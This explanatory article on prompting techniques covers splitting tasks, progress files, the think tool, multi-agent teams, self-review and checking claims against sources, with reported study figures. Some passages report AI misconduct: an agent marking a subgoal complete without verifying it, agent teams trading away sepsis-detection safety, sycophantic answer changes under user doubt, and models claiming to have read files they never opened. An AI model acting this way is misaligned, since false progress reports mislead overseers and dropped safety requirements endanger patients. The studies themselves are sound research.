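In Apple's Tower of Hanoi experiments, models that were given a solution method in the prompt still had to write the whole solution in one response, and they failed at around eight disks. Splitting the work and voting on each move made the same kind of method work for a million moves.

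But people decided how to split the task, including the strategy, what counted as one step and what information each call needed. Every move also had one correct answer that software could compare exactly. Meyerson and colleagues describe this as a test of execution rather than of the insight needed to find a strategy, and acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle. In a preliminary experiment, a version that chose its own splits multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers perfectly and reached 95% on six-digit numbers, though multiplication also has exact answers and a familiar method.

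### To-do lists and progress files

Most long tasks have no fixed list of steps. An agent is a model that works in a loop, calling tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter and choosing its next action based on the results. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a common failure called "task-state loss", in which the agent loses track of what the task requires, what it has done, what it has produced or what it has found out.

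A to-do list keeps some of this information in view. A progress file stores it outside the conversation, so the agent can read it again when the conversation has grown too long and a new one begins. For an agent that checks a company's invoices, the file might look like this:

| Step | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the March invoices | Done | 42 files in the folder |
| Match them to payments | Done | 40 matched, no payment for numbers 17 and 31 |
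| Write to the two customers | Next | – |

The evidence column matters because agents can tick off steps too easily. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to check a user's to-do items on a website. The agent divides the task into four subgoals and records its progress as [1, 1, 0, 0] after the first two, which involved opening pages and can be confirmed from the action log. The third was to review the list of items. The agent marked it as complete because it had listed the items in its own reasoning, so the record would have been the same if it had misread the page.

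One remedy is to update the progress record only after a separate check. *StructAgent* (2026) describes a system of this kind that improved several models' performance on long computer tasks. The system also changed how the agent planned and recovered from failures, so the improvement can't be credited to the progress record alone.

Two other experiments come closer to testing the written plan by itself:

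- *Aligning Progress and Feasibility* (2026) tested agents on household tasks in a text-based simulation. Adding an explicit list of stages to examples of successful attempts raised the success rate to 92% and shortened the average attempt from 21.6 steps to 16.4.
- *Bridging Thought and Action* (2026) gave a simulated robot a saved plan, with or without software that forced its tool calls to follow the plan. With 20 trials per task, the researchers concluded that enforcing the plan was critical to reliable navigation over several stages.

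The second result suggests that a progress file may do little if the agent can ignore it. But an agent forced to follow a bad plan can't adapt when a tool returns something unexpected.

### Anthropic's "think" tool

Anthropic's *The "think" tool* (March 2025) recommends a different aid for long tasks, a tool that an agent can call between other actions to write down a thought. As the software developer Simon Willison noted in *The "think" tool* (2025), the tool itself does nothing. It finds no new information and only adds the text to a log. It is meant to give the model a place to reason about what other tools have returned, for example to check whether a customer's ticket meets all the conditions for a refund.

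Anthropic tested it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on τ-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations, and on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems.

| Test | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | 37.0% | 57.0%, with added advice on how to think |
| τ-bench, retail | 78.3% | 81.2% |
| SWE-bench | – | 1.6% better on average |

Some of the 20-point gain in the airline test may have come from better instructions, because the prompt in that condition also included examples of how to reason about airline requests. Without these examples, the tool helped less and did about as well as extended thinking, Claude's built-in reasoning. Anthropic didn't report a test of the examples without the tool, so their separate effect is unknown. The smaller gain in the retail test, where the tool was used without added examples, is a better estimate of what the tool contributed.

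In 2025, Anthropic found that a think tool did not improve results on simple instructions or on tasks that needed only one tool call or several independent ones. In December of that year, it added a note recommending extended thinking instead in most cases, because that feature had improved. Docker's documentation page *Think Tool* also calls such a tool unnecessary for models with built-in reasoning. Like "Let's think step by step", the advice to add a think tool became less useful as models' built-in reasoning improved.

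### When several agents share the work

A developer can also give each part to a different agent. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the test data, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

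Teams usually chose less safety than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, teams caught a share of sepsis cases that was 59 percentage points lower than the share single agents caught. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and about one point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. More capable models didn't always have larger gaps. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

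The researchers attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. In the sepsis task, teams tested the combined program less often than single agents did, found fewer of its failures, and were less likely to fix the ones they found. Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average across the models. After the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to four points. Another Claude model identified these behaviours by reading the transcripts, so the measurements may contain errors. The same behaviours explained less of the gap on the news task.

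Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several changes to the teams:

| Change | Effect on the safety gap |
|---|---|
| A group chat | Some improvement with two models on the sepsis task, but unreliable overall |
| Review of each part by other agents or the manager | No reliable improvement, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems |
| One programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file | Often a large improvement, but uneven across models |
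| A safety specification that the manager writes before dividing the work | A modest and uneven improvement |
| A safety lead and a specification together | The most reliable improvement, although a gap of eight points remained for one model on the news task |

Reviewing the parts may have failed because the problem was in the combined program. The safety lead was responsible for testing the whole program and had the power to change any part of it. The specification had little effect on how often teams tested, but it seems to have helped by making individual agents more cautious.

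A lower safety score here means that a team produced a cheaper and riskier program, not that it did worse work. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, had already found that teams served business goals better than single agents did. But both goals in the new study were explicit, and anyone who expects a team to balance them as a single agent does could be badly wrong. The study used only Claude models, so the size of the gap may differ for other models.

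### Choosing whether to split

Splitting is most promising when the parts don't depend on each other, someone already knows the steps, and a program or person can check each result. Converting 500 addresses to a standard format meets all three conditions. Each address can have its own model call, and software can reject any result without a valid postcode. An error in one address doesn't affect the other 499, so errors don't compound as they do in Tower of Hanoi.

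A contract is harder to divide. If each call includes only one clause, the model may misread clause 14 because it hasn't seen a definition in clause 2. Sending the definitions with every clause would help, but the model could still miss a conflict between clauses 14 and 20. A single call with the whole contract may be better, perhaps with a final list of clauses to confirm that the model hasn't skipped any.

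When nobody knows the steps in advance, listing every sub-problem at the start can commit the model to a wrong approach. Someone debugging a program, for example, usually chooses the second test after seeing the result of the first. Asking one question at a time, as in self-ask, suits such tasks better than a fixed plan, and an agent can use a progress file to record which causes it has ruled out.

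Most of the evidence for prompts that split a task comes from models without built-in reasoning. A reasoning model can already plan in its rationale, so asking it to "make a plan first" probably adds little. Techniques that change what happens outside the response are more durable: a fresh call given only the information it needs, a check before the next part begins, or a saved record that the agent has to follow.

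## Asking a model to review its own answer

A simple way to check a model's answer is to send it back and ask the model to look for mistakes. On logic puzzles whose solutions are easy to check, self-review has raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. On questions that a model already mostly gets right, it has often lowered accuracy, because the model changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong ones to right.

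The usual loop has three calls. The model first answers the question. It then criticises that answer, following an instruction such as "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." Finally, it writes a new answer based on the problems it found. Some versions combine the critique and revision in one call, and some repeat the loop several times.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) give one example of GPT-3.5 correcting a wrong answer on review and one of it abandoning a right answer. In the first problem, a host invites 16 friends and buys 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, at $2 each, because a quarter of them won't come. The model subtracted the absent guests and then also multiplied by 0.75, which gave $18. On review, it corrected the answer to $24. In the second problem, the model correctly calculated that a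 month's yogurt would cost $75. On review, it reported a mistake in that calculation and changed its answer.

### How a review changes accuracy

The recovery rate (wrong answers corrected) and the harm rate (right answers spoiled) combine with the initial accuracy to determine the result:

change in accuracy = (1 − initial accuracy) × recovery rate − initial accuracy × harm rate

Suppose a review corrects 40% of a model's wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones. If the model gets 60 of 100 questions right at first, the review corrects 16 of the 40 wrong answers and spoils 3 of the 60 right ones, a net gain of 13 points. If the model gets 90 right at first, the review corrects 4 wrong answers and spoils 4.5 right ones on average, a net loss of half a point.

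A review breaks even when the two terms are equal. Rearranging them shows that accuracy rises only if:

recovery rate / harm rate > initial accuracy / (1 − initial accuracy)

In the example, the ratio on the left is 40 / 5 = 8. The ratio it has to beat grows quickly as the model improves:

| Initial accuracy | Ratio needed to break even | Change with 40% recovery and 5% harm |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | +13.0 points |
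| 80% | 4 | +4.0 points |
| 90% | 9 | −0.5 points |
| 95% | 19 | −2.8 points |
| 99% | 99 | −4.6 points |

The break-even accuracy is recovery rate / (recovery rate + harm rate), or about 89% here. If both rates stayed constant, repeated reviews would move any model's accuracy towards 89%, so a model that started at 95% would get steadily worse. In practice, the rates change between rounds because the errors that remain are ones the model has already missed.

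In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) counted how many answers a range of open models corrected and how many they spoiled when revising. Four of the results show how much initial accuracy matters. BoolQ is a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

| Model and test | Initial accuracy | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 |
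| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their errors. The smaller one changed right answers to wrong ones more than three times as often, yet it gained 25.5 points because it had few right answers to lose. Olmo corrected a smaller share of its errors than Llama 3.1 70B, but it came out ahead by leaving almost all its right answers alone.

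### Early gains that relied on the answer key

In 2023, several papers reported that models could improve their reasoning by reviewing it. Huang and colleagues found that two of these methods had used the correct answers to decide when to stop. The software ended the review once an answer was right, so the model could never change a right answer to a wrong one, and accuracy could not fall. On a multiple-choice test, even picking another option at random after each wrong answer would raise accuracy.

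The team repeated the experiments with and without this stopping rule. CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and HotpotQA contains questions that require linking several facts.

| Model and test | First answer | Review, stopped by the true answer | Two rounds of review without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
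| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Every result improved with the rule and was worse after two rounds without it. Without the rule, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two, a net loss of 13 correct answers in a sample of 200 questions. GPT-3.5 did worst on CommonSenseQA, where the wrong options often sound relevant and a request to find problems may push the model towards one of them.

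An instruction to "find problems" implies that there are some, so the team also tried more neutral wordings on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 70B, including one that began, "Assume that this answer could be either correct or incorrect." None of the three wordings raised either model's accuracy on GSM8K or CommonSenseQA. On GSM8K, GPT-4-Turbo lost between half a point (a single question) and 3.5 points after one round, depending on the wording. Llama 2 fell from 62.0% to between 30.5% and 41.5% after two rounds. Better wording could therefore prevent most of the loss in accuracy in the stronger model.

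### A vote or a better first prompt

Some methods have several copies of a model criticise one another. In the version that Huang and colleagues tested, three copies of GPT-3.5 answered a GSM8K problem, read each other's answers and revised their own over two rounds of debate. A single response was right 76.7% of the time. The researchers compared the debate with a majority vote over the same number of responses:

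| Responses | Debate | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

The debate did worse than a vote that involved no criticism, though it compares well with a single response. Huang and colleagues suggest that debate works mainly as an indirect way of voting. The vote also took less computation than the table implies, because its calls didn't include the other copies' answers.

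Another apparent gain came from an incomplete first prompt. The model had to write a passage using all of 20 to 30 given concepts, but the original prompt didn't clearly state that every concept was required. In the review, the model then had to identify any missing concepts, and GPT-3.5's coverage rose from 53.0% to 61.1%. When the team put the requirement into the first prompt, coverage reached 81.8% in one call. Adding the review to that prompt brought the total to seven calls and reduced coverage to 75.1%.

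A user can avoid this mistake by adding to the first prompt any requirement that appears only in the review instruction, such as a word limit or a list of points to cover.

### Problems with answers that are easy to check

Huang and colleagues tested models that are now several generations old. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found much better results with newer models, especially on Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. In a SAT problem, the solver must make each variable true or false so that every one of a list of conditions holds. For example:

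- A or B is true.
- A is false or C is true.
- B is false or C is false.

Making A and C true and B false satisfies all three conditions. One problem in the study had 19 variables and 40 conditions. There are 524,288 ways to set the variables, but checking a proposed answer takes just one pass through the conditions. So a model that can't reliably find a solution may still recognise a wrong answer.

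The recovery and harm rates below follow from the researchers' counts.

| Model | First answer | After review | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 50% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 58% | Under 1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 68% | Under 1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

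Four of the five models changed almost no right answers to wrong ones, so even Gemini 3 Pro improved, though its initial accuracy was already 97%. A review that really checks the answer should have this result, because a correct solution meets every condition and so there is no reason to change it.

Results were less impressive on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 11.0% to 13.5% on 200 multiple-choice questions, which was not a statistically significant difference. It corrected 22 wrong answers but changed 17 of its 22 right answers to wrong ones, a pattern that looks more like guessing again than checking. The model still came out slightly ahead because it started with so few right answers. The same 77% harm rate would severely lower the score of a model with high accuracy.

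Stav and colleagues also examined 23 kinds of task from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. Two other language models rated how easy it was to verify an answer to each kind. Tasks with answers rated easier to verify tended to gain more from review, with a rank correlation of 0.65 (1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship). Review raised scores by 16.2 points on logic-grid puzzles and lowered them by 4.3 on film recommendations. When the five reviewed models were analyzed individually, the correlation was statistically significant for three, but not for Gemini 3 Pro or Mistral Large.

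Some of these gains may come from differences between the prompts rather than from reviewing. For BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the first prompt described the model as a "precise short-answer engine" and asked for an answer in a fixed format, while the final prompt said it could think step by step. Part of the improvement may therefore come from written reasoning. For SAT, only the review prompt told the model to check each condition in turn, and nobody tested whether the same instruction would have worked in the first prompt.

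The study also didn't compare reviewing with another method that used the same amount of compute, such as a majority vote over several first attempts. A vote might help less on SAT, where a problem can have many solutions, so correct answers may differ. But the experiment still doesn't show whether reviewing one answer is better than using the same compute on a longer first attempt.

### Results across 29 open models

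Zhang's larger study covered 29 models with up to 123 billion parameters on BoolQ, GSM8K and Corr2Cause. Corr2Cause tests whether a model can tell if a causal claim follows from a set of correlations. Each combination of a model and a test counts as one setting.

| Test | Settings | Settings in which review lowered accuracy | Largest gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 28 | 20 | 1.7 |
| GSM8K | 28 | 10 | 25.5 |
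| Corr2Cause | 26 | 9 | 27.6 |

Most models started above 80% on BoolQ, so they had little room to improve and many correct answers that a review could change to wrong ones. Some losses were large. Devstral 2, the largest model in the study, fell from 91.4% to 30.5%. Zhang counted answers that the marking program couldn't read as wrong, so either the model reversed most of its answers or many of the new ones were in a form the program couldn't read.

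The large gain on GSM8K started from a low baseline. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% after review, but even the higher figure is only about half of what the same model scored with written steps in the experiments by Sprague and colleagues. Qwen2.5 72B, a much larger model, also started at only 40.9% in Zhang's test, so the first prompts probably left models little room to reason. For someone using these models, asking for steps in the first call would be far better than asking for a review afterwards.

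A review can also look harmless because it does nothing. In Zhang's test, Olmo 3 7B got the same 533 GSM8K problems right before and after reviewing its answers, so the extra call was wasted. The prompt for this test told the model to keep its answer unless it could identify a definite mistake, and the software treated unclear replies as a decision to keep it.

The effect was small in medicine, where the baseline was fairer. In *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini reason step by step before giving a first answer, then review it up to ten times or until they accepted it.

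| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA, US medical licensing questions | 87.8% → 88.8% | 74.8% → 76.0% |
| HeadQA, Spanish specialist exams | 91.4% → 90.6% | 79.1% → 79.1% |
| PubMedQA, questions about research abstracts | 70.8% → 69.0% | 71.6% → 69.6% |

GPT-4o accepted its first answer more than 85% of the time on each test, and additional rounds didn't reliably help either model. The loss on HeadQA was two questions out of 244. The one-point gain on MedQA was about 13 questions out of 1,273, which is small for a procedure that calls the model at least twice per question.

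### Why models miss their own mistakes

To correct an answer deliberately, a model has to notice that something is wrong, find the mistake and fix it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested these abilities separately on the wrong answers that three older models gave to 500 of the harder GSM8K problems.

| Model | Initial accuracy | Wrong answers it recognised as wrong | Wrong answers it corrected |
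|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 81.5% | 26.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 10.1% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 56.7% | 16.7% |

Claude 3 Haiku detected few of its errors but corrected more than GPT-3.5 did, probably because solving a problem again can fix an error the model never detected. GPT-3.5's 81.5% detection rate is hard to interpret because Li tested only wrong answers, and a model that labelled every answer wrong would score 100%.

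DeepSeek-Chat was the most accurate model and corrected the smallest share of its errors. Li suggests that stronger models make deeper mistakes, such as misunderstanding the problem, while weaker ones make more arithmetic errors. This is plausible, but the models classified their own errors, and DeepSeek-Chat's correction rate comes from only five corrections in 30 attempts. If the rates are right, a review would raise DeepSeek-Chat's accuracy only if it changed less than 1.1% of its right answers to wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, the limit is 13.6%.

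Li also gave each model its own guess about where the mistake was. This reduced the correction rate from 26.8% to 15.5% for GPT-3.5 and from 29.1% to 12.8% for Claude 3 Haiku. Li says the hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek-Chat's corrections rose from five to eight. Zhang cites an earlier study by Tyen and colleagues in which models could correct a mistake once they knew its true location but had trouble finding it. The problem in Li's test may therefore have been inaccurate hints.

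Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, tested whether a model avoids the fault it has just discussed. They asked eight models to invent questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses problems with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The new questions had to work the same way without copying existing ones.

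Models produced valid questions 23% of the time at first and 44% after they explained their failures and tried again. However, 85% of the failed retries had the same type of fault as the original. Because a few types of fault were so common, Weatherhead and colleagues estimate that 75% would have matched by chance, about 10 points less than the observed rate.

A plain retry worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written reflection, which suggests that much of the gain came from having another attempt. Only questions that a panel of other models had rejected went back for revision, so, as with Huang and colleagues' stopping rule, the models had no chance to make good work worse. The rise from 23% to 44% is therefore weak evidence of how well a review works when a model must apply it to everything it writes.

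### When the mistake appears to come from someone else

A model may be more likely to criticise a claim that isn't labelled as its own. Chat software labels each piece of text with a role, such as user message, model reasoning or tool result. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong claim in a model's reasoning, for example that 5 × 16 = 96, and asked the model to check its reasoning. In some cases, they first repeated the same claim under another role.

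The table shows how often models explicitly identified the claim as wrong. Each row covers 30 problems. In the ordering puzzles, the wrong claim was about which of two items ranked higher.

| Model and task | In its own reasoning | As a user's message | As a tool result | As a saved memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, math | 16.7% | 43.3% | 43.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, math | 0% | 60.0% | 3.3% | 86.7% |
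| Llama 3.3 70B, ordering puzzles | 0% | 93.3% | 26.7% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4o, math | 40.0% | 90.0% | 86.7% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, math | 53.3% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 93.3% |

In ten of 12 combinations of models and tasks, at least one of the other roles produced a significant increase. No single role worked best in every combination. The researchers had selected problems on which the model failed to mention the planted error when it simply continued, so these figures don't measure how often models overlook mistakes in normal use.

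Repeating a claim also draws attention to it, which could have explained the whole effect. To test this, Chen and colleagues repeated the claim inside Qwen2.5's own reasoning, and the rate rose by only 6.7 points. Putting the claim between neutral markers raised the rate by up to 23.3 points, compared with 53.3 points for the memory label. General warnings did little. Telling the model that its earlier thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate from 16.7% to 3.3%.

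The large differences were in whether the model named the error. The accuracy of its final answers didn't change significantly, though with 30 problems per setting, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change. Models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim. For now, the result matters most to someone who reads the model's reasoning and wants it to point out mistakes.

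Pasting an answer into a new conversation and asking for a review of "this draft" would be reasonable to try, but it differs from what Chen and colleagues tested. They repeated a single claim that they knew was wrong. With a whole answer, the model would still have to find the mistake, and the "draft" label might also make it more critical of correct work.

### Reasoning models that already review

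Reasoning models often reach an answer and then write "wait" or check it another way. To measure what this adds, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 rationales from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of math problems. They used another language model to find every point where a rationale reached a possible answer. People checked a sample of these points and judged that the model had identified 94% of them correctly.

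More than 90% of the later reflections confirmed the previous answer, and in most cases less than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The reasoning after the first candidate answer used 16.8% to 47.8% of a model's tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. Models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. These figures exclude any checking a model did before its first answer, so they don't measure the full value of self-checking during reasoning.

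Kang and colleagues stopped the reasoning early, once a few plausible answers had appeared. This used 24.5% fewer tokens and lowered accuracy by up to 2.9%. The savings might justify the lost accuracy for a service that answers millions of routine questions, but perhaps not for a single important calculation.

Reflections seem more useful in training. The team trained versions of two smaller models on rationales that ended at different points, from the first possible answer to the sixth, keeping the total amount of text the same. Models trained on the longest rationales scored about four points higher than those trained on the shortest. Nearly all of the improvement, 3.75 points, came from more accurate first answers, and only 0.3 came from correcting them afterwards.

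d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for sudden changes of strategy in more than a million rationales, mostly from small models. Such changes appeared in about 6% of them and usually went with lower accuracy. In the smallest model's math rationales, accuracy was 14% with a change of strategy and 33% without one. Harder problems probably cause both more changes and more errors, but an 8-point difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same problem. This still doesn't prove that changing strategy causes errors, because a model may change course only after an attempt has started to go wrong.

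A prompted second pass did better. The researchers queried the same small model again with the cue "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Accuracy on 500 math problems rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Across 320,000 pairs of attempts, the second pass corrected 50,574 wrong answers and spoiled 23,500 right ones. These counts imply that the model corrected 23.3% of its wrong answers and spoiled 22.8% of its right ones, so it gained only because about two-thirds of its first answers were wrong. At the same rates, a model that started above 51% accuracy would get worse.

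Larger reasoning models gained less from an added review. In the tests by Stav and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro improved from 80.9% to 82.3% on the questions in BIG-Bench Extra Hard that weren't multiple choice. Zhang found that Phi-4-reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, improved from 95.5% to 95.9% on GSM8K but lost 9.5 points on BoolQ. Routinely asking a reasoning model to check again will therefore probably help little, and it can lower accuracy, so its effect is worth testing.

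### How the wording changes the result

People often ask for a review by expressing doubt. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) tested ten models on seven tasks, using five follow-ups to the first answer.

| Follow-up | Answers changed | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 23.5% | −7.2 |
| "Are you sure?" | 27.3% | −8.1 |
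| The user claims a PhD in linguistics and disagrees | 47.0% | −17.9 |
| The user says a teacher called the answer wrong | 54.4% | −22.8 |
| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 57.3% | −22.9 |

The last three follow-ups add an opinion from the user, which self-review lacks. Models tend to change their answers to match such opinions, which researchers call sycophancy. But even the two neutral questions lowered accuracy by seven or eight points.

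Every model changed its wrong answers more often than its right ones, but not often enough to improve accuracy. GPT-4 started at 88% accuracy, so to break even it needed a recovery rate more than seven times its harm rate. It changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones, a ratio of about three, so it would have lost accuracy even if every changed wrong answer had become right.

Zhang compared five review instructions on BoolQ with 11 newer models, keeping their first answers the same. The instructions ranged from strongly encouraging the model to keep its answer to strongly encouraging it to change it. All five lowered average accuracy. The smallest drop came from a neutral request to double-check, which told the model to change its answer only if the passage clearly contradicted it. Models pushed to change their answers lost more correct answers than they gained.

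Telling a model to keep its answer unless it finds a specific error is therefore a sensible default. It won't suit every task, because a model that rarely changes its answer also corrects few errors. At the other extreme, when Stav and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 review its play in a word-association game, it replaced its clue 98.7% of the time and its score fell. When a model changes its answer almost every time, this suggests that the instruction to review is working as a request for a different answer.

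### Reviewing only some answers

A review is most likely to help when the first answer is wrong, so it makes sense to review only doubtful answers. Zhang trained small statistical models, called gates, to decide which answers to review. A gate uses features of the first answer, such as its format and the probabilities that the language model gave to "yes" and "no", to predict whether a review would help. Training a gate requires a set of questions with known answers.

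| Model and test | Never review | Always review | Let the gate decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 21.7% | 20.9% | 20.9% |

The gate turned a harmful review into a useful one for Qwen2.5 7B on BoolQ. For Llama 3.1 8B, almost all of the improvement came from the review itself. For Qwen3-Coder, the gate missed a gain of nearly 28 points. Comparing a gate only with the first answers would hide the last two problems, so a fair test should also compare it with always reviewing. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the surviving records don't confirm that every gate was tested on questions it hadn't learned from.

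d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found further support for selective review. The gain from their prompted second pass was larger for the fifth of answers in which the model had been most uncertain, judging by how widely it spread its probabilities over possible next tokens. Most people who use a chat application can't see these probabilities. For them, a failed test or a source that contradicts the answer is a better reason to ask for a revision, since it also gives the model new information.

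Before adding a review step to a regular process, anyone can test it on past questions and count the wrong answers it corrects and the right answers it spoils. At 90% accuracy, a sample of 200 questions contains only 20 wrong answers, so each correction changes the estimated share of wrong answers that the review corrects by five points. If the review corrects five answers and spoils four, accuracy rises by half a point, which is too little to justify at least one extra call for every question.

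## Checking claims against sources, tools and tests

A review is more likely to help when it gives the model something the first answer lacked, such as a web page, an error message or a test result. In a 2023 experiment, reviewing with a search engine raised ChatGPT's accuracy on one set of factual questions from 51.8% to 62.0%, while the same review without the search engine raised it only to 55.2%. But asking a model for a check doesn't guarantee that it does one. In tests from 2026, leading models often produced claims of having read files they never opened.

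### Asking about each fact on its own

Chain-of-Verification is a halfway case. It uses no outside source, but it makes the model recall each fact again without seeing its first answer. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describe four steps:

1. **Draft:** The model answers the question as usual.
2. **Questions:** It reads the draft and writes questions that would test the facts in it.
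3. **Answers:** It answers those questions, ideally without the draft in view.
4. **Revision:** It compares the answers with the draft and writes a corrected version.

Here is a shortened version of their example, in which a user asks for politicians who were born in New York City:

| Draft | Verification question | Answer | Final list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillary Clinton | Where was Hillary Clinton born? | Chicago | Removed |
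| Donald Trump | Where was Donald Trump born? | Queens, New York City | Kept |
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | Where was Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez born? | The Bronx, New York City | Kept |

A model tends to repeat what is already in its context, so if the draft is still there, the model may again put Clinton among the New Yorkers. The researchers tested this with Llama 65B, an early open model. In the joint version, the model wrote the questions and answers together, with the draft in its context. In the two-step version, a second call received only the questions. In the factored version, each question had its own call. For biographies, they also tried an extra call per question to compare the answer with the draft.

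| Version | Correct items, simple lists | Correct items, harder lists | Supported facts, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17% | 12% | 55.9% |
| Joint | 29% | 15% | 60.8% |
| Two-step | 36% | 21% | – |
| Factored | 32% | 22% | 63.7% |
| Factored, with explicit comparison | – | – | 71.4% |

Hiding the draft helped on every task in the table. Answering each question in a separate call made less difference, and on the simple lists it was slightly worse than answering all the questions together.

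The method works because the model answered about 70% of the individual questions correctly, while only about 17% of the names in its simple lists were right. Suppose a draft has 100 names, 17 of them right, and the model is 70% accurate on questions about right and wrong names alike. It keeps about 12 of the right names and at most 25 of the 83 wrong ones, so about a third of the final list is correct, which is close to the measured results.

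The two-step version cut the average number of wrong names per list from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut the number of right names from 0.59 to 0.38. Someone who wanted a reasonably complete list would have been little better off. The result was better for the biographies, which shrank from 16.6 facts to 12.3. That works out to about half as many unsupported facts and only slightly fewer supported ones.

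Open questions also worked better than yes-or-no questions. On the harder lists, when each question had its own call, 22% of items were correct with open questions and 19% with yes-or-no questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever a yes-or-no question stated, so "Where was Clinton born?" is a better check than "Was Clinton born in New York?"

These figures are dated, and the gain on a current model could be much smaller. *When to Rethink* (2026) tested a related method on models that accept images, in which the model writes and answers one, two or three questions before judging its first answer. Results depended heavily on the wording of the check, and adding questions didn't reliably make the check stronger.

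A newer model also wouldn't remove the method's main limitation. If a model has learned a false fact, it may give the same false answer every time, and the check then confirms the mistake. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) raises this concern about specialised fields such as engineering, where a model's knowledge may be limited or out of date. In the biography test, Perplexity, which searched for sources, still did better on the rarest facts.

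### The same review with and without a tool

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) gave models outside tools for checking their answers. For factual questions, the model wrote Google queries and received up to 400 characters from the top result. For math problems, it wrote a Python program and received an error message or the program's result. In a third task, the model had to continue a text without being offensive, and a rating service called Perspective API returned feedback such as "The text has 39% toxicity of insult". After each check, the model wrote a critique and revised its answer, for up to three or four rounds.

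The researchers then ran the same loop without the tools, so the model had to rely on its own judgement. These are the results for ChatGPT:

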